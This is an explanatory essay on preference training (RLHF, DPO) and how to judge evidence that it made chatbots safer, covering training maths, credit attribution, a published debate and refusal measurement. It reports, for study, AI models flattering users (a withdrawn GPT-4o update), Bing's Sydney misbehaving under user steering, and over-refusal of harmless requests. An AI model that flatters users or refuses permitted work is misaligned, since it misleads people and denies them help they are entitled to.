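# Preference-based training and the safety of deployed chatbots: what the evidence shows and how to judge it

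## How a chatbot is trained and where preferences enter

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model inside a product. The model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes an answer one token at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in several rounds of training. In one of those rounds, called preference training, a person or a program compares answers to the same request and marks one as better, and developers use these judgements to adjust the weights. In public debate, people often credit or blame the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when chatbots refuse dangerous requests, refuse harmless ones, seem biased or even-handed, state falsehoods confidently,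 or flatter users.

To judge whether preference training is responsible for any of this, it helps to know what the rounds of training are, because a finished model carries the effects of all of them at once.

### From raw text to an assistant

Developers first pretrain the network on web pages, books and code, adjusting the weights so that it predicts each next token a little better. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, reports that this usually involves between 5 and more than 50 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert illustrates this with the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A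 chat model built on it gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

Post-training is everything after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write example answers to a range of requests and the developer trains the network to predict those answers token by token. The method is the same as in pretraining, but with far less text. Because SFT only gives the model answers to copy, the model's own bad answers never enter the training, and nothing directly lowers their probability. In *Q&A 3*, a lecture answering viewers' questions, Lambert calls this a huge difference from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and the poor ones become less likely.

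The border between pretraining and post-training has blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly published models built by the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the institute ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion more, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The base model was therefore trained on assistant-like text before its first SFT example, so comparing "base" with "chat" versions can understate the effect of assistant-style data.

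### Two answers and a judgement

For many requests, nobody can write a rule that defines a good answer, and writing example answers by hand is slow. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. RLHF uses such judgements to train the chatbot.

Preference training begins with a prompt and two answers, which the developer usually samples from the SFT model. One of Lambert's examples is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing. A judge picks the other, which explains that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts walked around on the moon and came home safely.

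The developer collects many thousands of these choices and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is a second network, often a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer, and it takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out one number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

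In words: the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes that gap into a number between 0 and 1, so that no gap means an even chance and a large gap means near certainty. Fitting consists of adjusting the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

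$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost.

Suppose the reward model gives the rocket answer 2.0 and the Apollo answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge will choose the rocket answer 82 times in 100. If the judge does choose it, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20. If the judge chooses the Apollo answer instead, the loss is $-\log 0.18$, or 1.70, and training changes the weights more. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the gap unchanged, and so the prediction and the losses too. A reward therefore only ranks an answer against other answers to the same prompt, and is not a grade for quality or safety. It also doesn't record why the judge chose as they did. If judges lean towards longer or more agreeable answers, the reward model learns that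 preference too.

### Optimising against the reward, with a leash

Next comes the reinforcement learning. The model being trained, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, generates answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm, classically one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever text happens to get a high score, including strange text unlike anything the judges saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

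$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, each treated as a probability distribution over answers. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the starting one. This divergence is the average, over answers that the new model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the SFT model it started from. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops its answers from collapsing into a single high-scoring one.

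The problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of the two moon answers, then with $\beta = 1$ the ideal model gives the rocket answer about 4.5 times as often as the Apollo answer, which reproduces the judges' 82%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 20 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds three million to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a moderate preference among judges into an answer the model gives almost every time, and whether it does depends a lot on $\beta$.

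### InstructGPT, where the recipe comes from

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to train language models to summarise text. The version for a general assistant dates from 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

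OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test for spotting harmful text and for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on its Playground website, and over 96% of the data was in English. For supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote answers to prompts from a set of about 13,000. For the reward model, which used 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the model being trained had 175 billion, because larger reward models proved unstable.

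The three stages were not fully separate. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, so preference data had already influenced which model served as the "before" in a before-and-after comparison. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in next-token prediction on pretraining text to keep the model from getting worse on standard language tests. The models they call InstructGPT are the ones trained with this mixture. The contractors' priorities also changed. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even if a request was potentially harmful, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

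The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That is respectable for such a task, but more than a quarter of the pairwise judgements could have gone the other way with a different contractor. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

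### DPO, the shortcut

RLHF in this form is cumbersome. It needs several large networks at once, and the model in training has to keep generating fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reward model can drop out. Their starting point is the ideal solution above, which they solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

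The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer that is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which involves only the model in training and the starting model. Write $s(y)$ for the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. The loss for one comparison is then

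$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The objective is to raise the probability of the winning answer, relative to where it started, more than that of the losing one. Suppose $\beta$ is again 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the rocket answer and halved that of the Apollo answer. The two logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, half their difference is 0.69, and $\sigma(0.69)$ is 0.67. The implied probability that a judge would choose the rocket answer is now two in three, up from one in two at the start. Raising it to 82% would require a relative shift of 20 to 1, the same ratio as the ideal RLHF solution gave for that $\beta$.

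The two methods have the same objective in theory but differ in practice. DPO, as originally described, trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which may have come from another model. When the SFT model behind those pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute by SFT on only the preferred answers. Lambert, who has used DPO on several open models, estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. DPO was the dominant method for open models in 2024.

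### Answers that a program can check

The reward can be simpler for mathematics and code. A program checks the final answer against the known one, or runs the tests, and uses the result as the reward. Nobody needs to compare answers, and there is no reward model for the chatbot to exploit. Lambert traces the method's name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the Tülu 3 project of 2024, and its popularity to DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025. Developers now often leave out the drift penalty at this stage, though R1 kept it.

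Verifiable-reward training does not score tone, harm or candour. It can still change them because it updates the same weights, and without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, no explicit term limits that change. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 models learned mathematics without getting worse elsewhere. This is reassuring for that recipe but does not show what happens in much longer runs.

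### What developers add at deployment

Training ends with a fixed set of weights, but chatbots usually have other layers that can change what the user sees without changing the weights. A system prompt is text that the developer puts before the conversation to set rules, tone or a persona. Filters, which developers usually call classifiers, are separate models that inspect requests or answers and can trigger a block or another safeguard. Memory carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones.

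According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the version for general release, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5's test scores are close to those of Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger, and close to those of Claude Opus 4.8, a different model, where they do. Anthropic also reports in the card that some of the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. The company largely addressed this by rewriting the system prompt on its claude.ai website, and left fixing it in training to future releases. Someone who tests the weights without that prompt may therefore see a problem that the website's users no longer see.

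Developers' own tests can also leave out system-level safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for the model without these safeguards, both on benchmarks of safe answers to challenging prompts and on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

### Who does the judging now

InstructGPT's judges were paid, screened and instructed, and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harm with feedback from an AI model working from a short list of written principles. Human judgement still entered through the choice of principles. One stated aim was to save time, because developers would no longer have to collect new human labels when they changed the objective. Another was to have the assistant explain its objections to harmful requests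 instead of giving evasive answers. By 2026, according to Lambert, much of the feedback in what people still call RLHF comes from AI.

Product users are the newest group to judge responses. ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used those ratings as an additional reward signal. It wrote the piece after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. A thumbs-up is a less controlled judgment than a comparison, because the user typically sees only one answer and has no guidelines to follow. OpenAI concedes that such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

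"Human feedback" may now mean ratings from contractors following written instructions, judgments from a model applying a list of principles, or approval from customers. There is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect on how a model refuses requests or flatters users.

### What is public about frontier recipes

That statement of May 2025 is also OpenAI's plainest description of how it trains ChatGPT. The company takes a base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from many sources. With these signals it tries to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its published account of intended behaviour), and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour at the end of training,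 but it did not publish the weighting. Each update also combines many small adjustments that staff have tested separately.

Later documents add some details. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate as part of GPT-5.2's training data. The training section of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. According to the card, this reasoning helps the model follow safety policies. The section does not mention preference data. In a June 2026 experiment, OpenAI used what it called a realistic post-training mixture, which was mostly standard reinforcement learning data with a small fraction aimed at beneficial traits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning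 data and human-preference data, without proportions. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a proprietary mix of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

Lambert, writing from the research side, says industrial post-training has a "shocking number of stages", with versions of a model that fork and merge again. He describes an emerging pattern in which a developer trains several specialist models in parallel and then uses them to train a single student model. He sees spending on computation rising at every stage and shifting towards verifiable rewards, while work on human preferences continues more slowly and gets less attention.

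The meaning of a claim about "RLHF" therefore depends on the model. The term refers to a single stage of InstructGPT's training, with a known pool of judges and a published objective, but a 2026 chatbot combines it with several other ingredients, and developers seldom disclose how large its share is. That share could be measured by the number of training examples, computing time or weight in the combined reward, and a signal that is small by one measure may be large by another. Open projects such as Olmo 3 are exceptions. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so anyone can test the model after SFT, after DPO and after training with verifiable rewards. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, outsiders generally get only the final model, with the deployment layers already in place.

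## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison

The claim "RLHF made chatbots safer" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the training, the behaviour, the system or the comparison. People who specify these differently can all be right about their own version and still seem to disagree.

### The four blanks

Some people use the term RLHF only for training on human comparisons, and others use it for all preference training. The difference is large for recent models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training for safety, accuracy and helpfulness that combined programmatic checks, rubrics applied by a judge model, and reward models calibrated to human judgements. Under the narrow definition, people's preferences enter this training only through the calibration. The broad definition also counts the rubrics, because they too determine which of several answers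 the training reinforces.

Whether training appears to have helped can depend on which behaviour is measured, even within a single run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) studies an agent that triages requests for medication refills. SFT on a safety protocol made the agent ask more questions. Its score on high-risk cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195, but its overall score fell from 0.386 to 0.318, largely because it over-investigated harmless requests. Reinforcement learning then made it ask fewer questions. The overall score rose to 0.431, but the high-risk score fell to 0.032, well below the untrained model's. A chatbot's average rating could likewise improve while its handling of high-risk cases gets worse.

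Sometimes people disagree only about which behaviours safety covers. The forum post *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?* asked whether an ordinary user acting in good faith would almost never see a model lie, break the law or promote hatred. Its author answered yes, going by gut feeling, but changed the answer to no after a commenter objected that models state falsehoods all the time. The models had not changed, but the author was now counting false statements as failures.

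A finding also applies to a particular system, which may be a research model trained for one paper, a released set of weights, or a product with a system prompt and filters. A finding about one may not hold for another, even when the same company built both. Reflection AI, for example, trained one "teacher" model for agentic work such as coding and another for alignment, then merged them into Beam by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers. The effects of reinforcement learning on the alignment teacher may not persist in Beam after the merger, or in a product after deployment.

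### Five possible comparisons

The comparison is the easiest blank to overlook, because the word "safer" sounds complete without it. There are at least five candidates.

Comparing a chatbot with its base model shows the combined effect of all post-training, so it can't separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The comparison is also hard to score, because a base model may respond to a harmful request by writing more requests, and a tester then has to decide whether to count that as a safe answer or as no answer.

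The SFT checkpoint is a closer baseline. Comparing against it shows what preference training added after that particular round of SFT. The result still depends on how the developer built the checkpoint, and preference data had already influenced InstructGPT's checkpoint.

A user or a regulator may care more about how the chatbot compares with the previous version of the product. That comparison shows how the update affected people, including the effects of any changes to the system prompt, filters and training data. It is the right comparison for deciding whether the update was a mistake, but because it combines the effects of all these changes, it is poor evidence of which one was responsible.

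Retraining the same model without the preference data comes closest to what people usually mean by "because of". The researcher still has to decide whether to leave that stage out or put the same effort into more SFT. More SFT is often the more realistic choice, because a company that couldn't use preference training would still want to ship a well-behaved assistant.

The last comparison is with a world in which nobody released the product. It is the one to use for questions about society, such as whether users are better off or whether rival companies sped up. Testing the model cannot answer these questions, because the answers depend on what users and rivals would have done without the product.

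### Dividing the credit: an example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory trains the same base model in every combination and measures the unsafe response rate each time. The figures are invented.

| Training after the base model | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| SFT only | 10% |
| Preference training only | 15% |
| SFT and preference training | 8% |

Together, the two kinds of training remove 32 percentage points. If the laboratory counts SFT first, SFT gets credit for 30 points and preference training for 2. If it counts preference training first, preference training gets 25 and SFT gets 7. Averaged over the two orders, preference training gets 13.5 points and SFT gets 18.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Preference training's share of the improvement is therefore 6%, 78% or 42%, depending on the method, and the arithmetic is correct in each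 case.

The figures differ so much because the two stages mostly fix the same answers. SFT alone removes 30 points and preference training alone removes 25, but using both removes only 32, not 55. If neither stage turns a safe answer into an unsafe one, then 2 of the 32 points could be removed only by preference training, 7 only by SFT, and 23 by either. No further measurement can settle which stage deserves credit for those 23. Preference training gets none of them if it is counted last and all of them if it is counted first. Averaging the two results splits the 23 points equally, which is a reasonable convention for sharing credit.

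Another option is to leave the shared points unassigned. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect by how the finished model would behave if only that stage had been skipped. In the example, this rule assigns 2 points to preference training, 7 to SFT, and the remaining 23 of the 32 to neither stage. It correctly shows that neither stage was necessary for most of the improvement. But a reader who took the 2 points as preference training's whole contribution would conclude that it hardly works, although it would have removed 25 points on its own.

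Real stages depend on one another in a further way, because the first changes what the second has to work with. Reflection AI found that the SFT checkpoint does predict how a model will behave after reinforcement learning, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically along the way. The company's report models the change with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

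Here $p$ is the share of answers that show some behaviour, and $L$ is its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. $g$ is how far the behaviour's reward lies above or below that of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the answers show the behaviour and shrinks towards zero when almost all or almost none do. The algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so it learns little about the behaviour when all of them show it or none do.

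For the invented model, $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at an unsafe response rate of 40% and 0.09 at 10%. Measured in percentage points rather than log-odds, the rate would at first fall about seven times as fast from 40% as from 10% under the same reward. Preference training would therefore look far more powerful straight after pretraining than after SFT, even with identical judges. Reflection AI fitted the constant to one run, and a companion equation for the reward itself then predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best of several attempts.

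Stages can also depend on each other. Beam's initial model rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so reinforcement learning had almost no such admissions to reward. The company therefore taught the behaviour by SFT first. If neither stage would have produced the behaviour alone, leaving out either one would remove the whole effect, and Zhang and colleagues' rule would credit each stage with all of it.

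Some real experiments have a similar layout to the invented table. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to the starting model made it safer than the SFT-based methods did, and reinforcement learning after other training made it safer still. The two single treatments therefore rank in the opposite order from the table, so the invented numbers should not be taken as typical. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews experiments on reasoning in which SFT checkpoints with better scores became weaker final models after identical reinforcement learning. It concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning "cannot be separated cleanly from the state from which it begins".

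### Which evidence can bear the claim

People cite five kinds of evidence in arguments about preference training. The table ranks them by how well each can show that the training changed behaviour.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled retraining | The effect of adding or removing preference training with everything else held equal | The models are small, or the result doesn't carry over to another base model or dataset |
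| Released checkpoint series | What each stage added in the order the developer used | No checkpoint shows the later stages without the earlier ones |
| Product changes | That behaviour changed for users at a known date, and sometimes changed back | Several alterations ship together |
| Developers' before-and-after reports | That scores on the developer's own tests moved | The developer picks the tests, the "before" model and what to publish |
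| Surveys across models | How common a behaviour is among models with different training | The models also differ in size, data, age and maker |

Controlled retraining is at the top because it can fill in every row of the invented example. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* compared the stages on two base models, using summarisation and instruction-following tasks. RLHF worked better than SFT on requests unlike those in training, but it made the answers much less varied. The comparison is clean, but it doesn't measure refusals or harm. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured safety when comparing two ways of training models for particular tasks. SFT disturbed the models' alignment more than verifiable-reward training did, and the gap was widest in safety, factuality and controllability. These results concern task training, so they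 provide little evidence about SFT meant to teach safe behaviour.

The result of even a clean experiment may not hold for another model. *Beyond SFT* (2025) gave the same safety examples to two models, one derived from DeepSeek-R1 and the other from the Granite family. The Granite model started out safer than the other but finished less safe. Size is another problem, because the models people most want to know about are too expensive to train repeatedly. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that researchers perhaps couldn't run such studies at the size of GPT-4. Failing to find an effect in a model the size of GPT-2 would not rule one out in larger models. Schulman was talking about the effects of pretraining data, but the same difficulty applies to preference data.

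Zhang and colleagues estimate a training stage's effect from a record of how the weights changed during training, which takes less computation than retraining. They checked the estimates by retraining with the stage skipped. In three-stage tests on photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps that follow the stage, so it is tighter for late stages such as preference training. But the method needs detailed training records, which outsiders don't have for commercial chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it will work on large models.

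Released checkpoints are real models of a useful size, and anyone can test them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took instructions that an early SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 had failed to follow and traced the same cases through twelve later checkpoints. The largest changes came during SFT, with smaller ones during verifiable-reward training. The design favours that result, because the failures were picked when SFT had barely begun and SFT had the first chance to correct them. A series of checkpoints can't remove this order-of-stages problem, because the developer trained the model in only one order.

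Product changes rank below checkpoints because the cause is harder to isolate, as with the flattering GPT-4o update, which combined several adjustments. They rank above developers' reports because outsiders can sometimes run their own tests on both versions, and because withdrawing an update gives a second observation. If the behaviour stops when the update is withdrawn, something in the update probably caused it. A full retraining experiment published by a developer should count as controlled evidence. The lower rank applies to the more common reports that give only a pair of scores.

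Surveys rank last as evidence of causes, though they are often the best source on how widespread a problem is. Suppose a survey finds that chatbots with more preference training refuse more harmful requests. Those chatbots may also be newer and larger, and come from companies with bigger safety teams, any of which could explain the difference.

### Did RLHF make systems safer or easier to sell?

An argument from early 2023 shows what happens when people don't state the comparison they are making. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, partly out of concern about the long-term dangers of AI. Critics who shared that concern thought the work had mainly made AI more profitable and so hastened the danger. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

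Most of Christiano's defence of RLHF is about research. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He argues that more ambitious methods, such as having models debate one another in front of a human judge, need the same machinery. He also argues that researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it and watching than by debating the question for years. He makes a smaller claim about deployed systems, that RLHF was a valuable way to fix the basic problems common in pretrained models.

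Christiano wrote that "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation learning (in effect, SFT) worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also wrote that people overestimate RLHF's effect on a system "relative to the counterfactual training techniques".

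The most forceful comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* came from Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. ChatGPT had just become very popular, and Habryka thought RLHF was roughly all that separated it from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought something like $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. He was therefore comparing ChatGPT with an earlier product, and AI investment with what it would have been without ChatGPT.

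Christiano replied by comparing a different pair of models, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. The difference between them looked real but modest. He thought ChatGPT's success had more to do with its training for conversation, how easily anyone could use it, and the public not having noticed how much language models had improved. He argued that supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. His baseline is therefore a similar chatbot trained another way.

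That pair is an imperfect comparison. As another commenter pointed out, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Human feedback had therefore shaped both models, but only the newer one had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model. Some people call both procedures RLHF, while others use the term only for the second. A modest gap between the two models is therefore some evidence about the value of the reinforcement learning step, but very little about the value of human judgements. OpenAI may also have trained the newer model on different data.

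Habryka's better argument was about control. He said reward-based training can aim at many targets, whereas it would have taken far more work to write example answers that reliably keep a chatbot from saying controversial things. Such statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another commenter guessed that RLHF helped only modestly with giving good answers and more with avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide on releases largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, "safer" and "easier to sell" partly overlap, since fewer bad answers would make a chatbot both. But some of the commercial gain has little to do with safety. Lambert also credits post-training with direct, conversational answers and a helpful, concise style, which made chatbots into products that people could use every day.

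In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made headlines for behaving badly. Habryka cited another user's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behavior as evidence that supervised training was not an adequate substitute. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though those models had no RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, and users exploited that to steer it. The episode supports neither side very strongly, because it involves only one chatbot from each company, relies on a guess about how one of them was trained, and the chatbots differed in several other ways.

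Schulman's later account is better informed and partly supports both positions. In the interview with Patel, he said that a single round of fine-tuning on answers written by people would not have been enough to make ChatGPT. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs, could have come "pretty close", though the work would have been "non-trivial". If so, Christiano was roughly right that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But Schulman's alternative still relies on people repeatedly correcting the model's answers, and he himself says it looks more like reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence for what a chatbot would have been like without human feedback.

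Another objection to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even when it is bound to happen, and that when it isn't, the harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. This reply is sound, but it also limits his own defence, because the fact that others would eventually have developed RLHF reduces both the commercial harm and the research benefit of his work without eliminating either.

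Christiano also objected that if Habryka's method were applied to every important cause, the investment credited to those causes would add up to far more than the actual total. A commenter replied that this can be legitimate. If two founders each needed the other to start a company, each founder's effect is the company's whole value, so the two effects add up to twice that value. In the invented example, the effects of removing each stage add up to only 9 of the 32 points, because the stages could replace each other. So the sum alone doesn't show that Habryka's estimate was too high.

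The two men came closer to agreeing once they said what they were estimating. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was between 2% and 5% of the total. Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree with that. He then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These estimates are for the release as a whole. RLHF's part in them depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have released without it, and the two had disagreed about that from the start.

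## Measuring whether refusals changed

Refusing dangerous requests is the behaviour people most often credit to preference training. Testers measure it by sending the model harmful requests and calculating the share that get harmful answers, called the unsafe response rate. This rate is a poor guide on its own, because a model can bring it to zero by refusing everything.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models only on refusals. Within a few training steps, the models were refusing nearly all harmful requests, but three of them were also refusing more than 80% of harmless ones by step 10, and the other two by step 30. All five would have looked successful on a test with only harmful requests, because such a test doesn't measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. When Zbib and colleagues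 mixed helpful answers into the training, the versions they selected refused about 90% to 93% of harmful requests and 14% to 23% of harmless ones.

A low unsafe response rate can also come from a broken model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) increased the randomness of an Olmo 3 checkpoint's word choices. At the highest setting, the checkpoint's compliance with SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories, fell to zero because its output had degenerated.

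Some answers are neither refusals nor unsafe, so the unsafe response rate also can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%. In a sample that Zbib and colleagues checked by hand, 44 answers to harmful requests were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

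### Phrases, judge models and people

The easiest way to score an answer is to search it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help", but this misses refusals that are worded differently. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested a small Brazilian-Portuguese model on 218 harmful requests, and their phrase search found no refusal in 6 of the answers. When they read those six, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real failure. The harmful share was therefore about 0.5%, compared with 2.8% based on the phrase search.

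Most recent studies use a judge model, which reads the request and the answer and assigns a label. Judges apply different standards, so rates from different judges are not comparable, and the choice of judge can change how models rank. Latif and colleagues scored answers to SORRY-Bench with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and the benchmark's own judge. With Haiku as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 had an unsafe response rate of 5.5% and the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B had a rate of 5.7%. With the benchmark's judge, the rates were 23.2% and 13.1%, so the small model appeared much safer.

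Some prompts produce no answer for the judge to score. GPT-5.5 returned nothing, or its provider blocked the request, on 17.6% of the prompts in AILuminate, a second set of harmful requests. Latif and colleagues counted these cases as safe, which is reasonable when evaluating the whole product but attributes the effect of the provider's filters to the model. Menezes and colleagues found that the judge can also refuse. Claude, acting as the judge, declined to score two of six safety questions whatever the answer was, and eight of their project's earlier reports had left those questions out of the average with no mention of the omission.

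Researchers usually check measurements of refusal against human judgments, though human readers also disagree. Two annotators who labelled 300 answers for Zbib and colleagues agreed 89% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal. Two judge models matched the final human labels 89% and 91% of the time.

A judge's errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if they are equal both times, and they may not be. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples and scored its answers to harmful Korean prompts before and after. In the run that people also checked, the judge's scores showed a rise of 14.1 percentage points in unsafe answers. Three native speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model wrote each answer, found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. The share of answers to harmless Korean prompts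 that the judge flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in how the model wrote. Preference training also changes how a model writes, so a judge could mismeasure its effect in the same way.

### What the first developers reported

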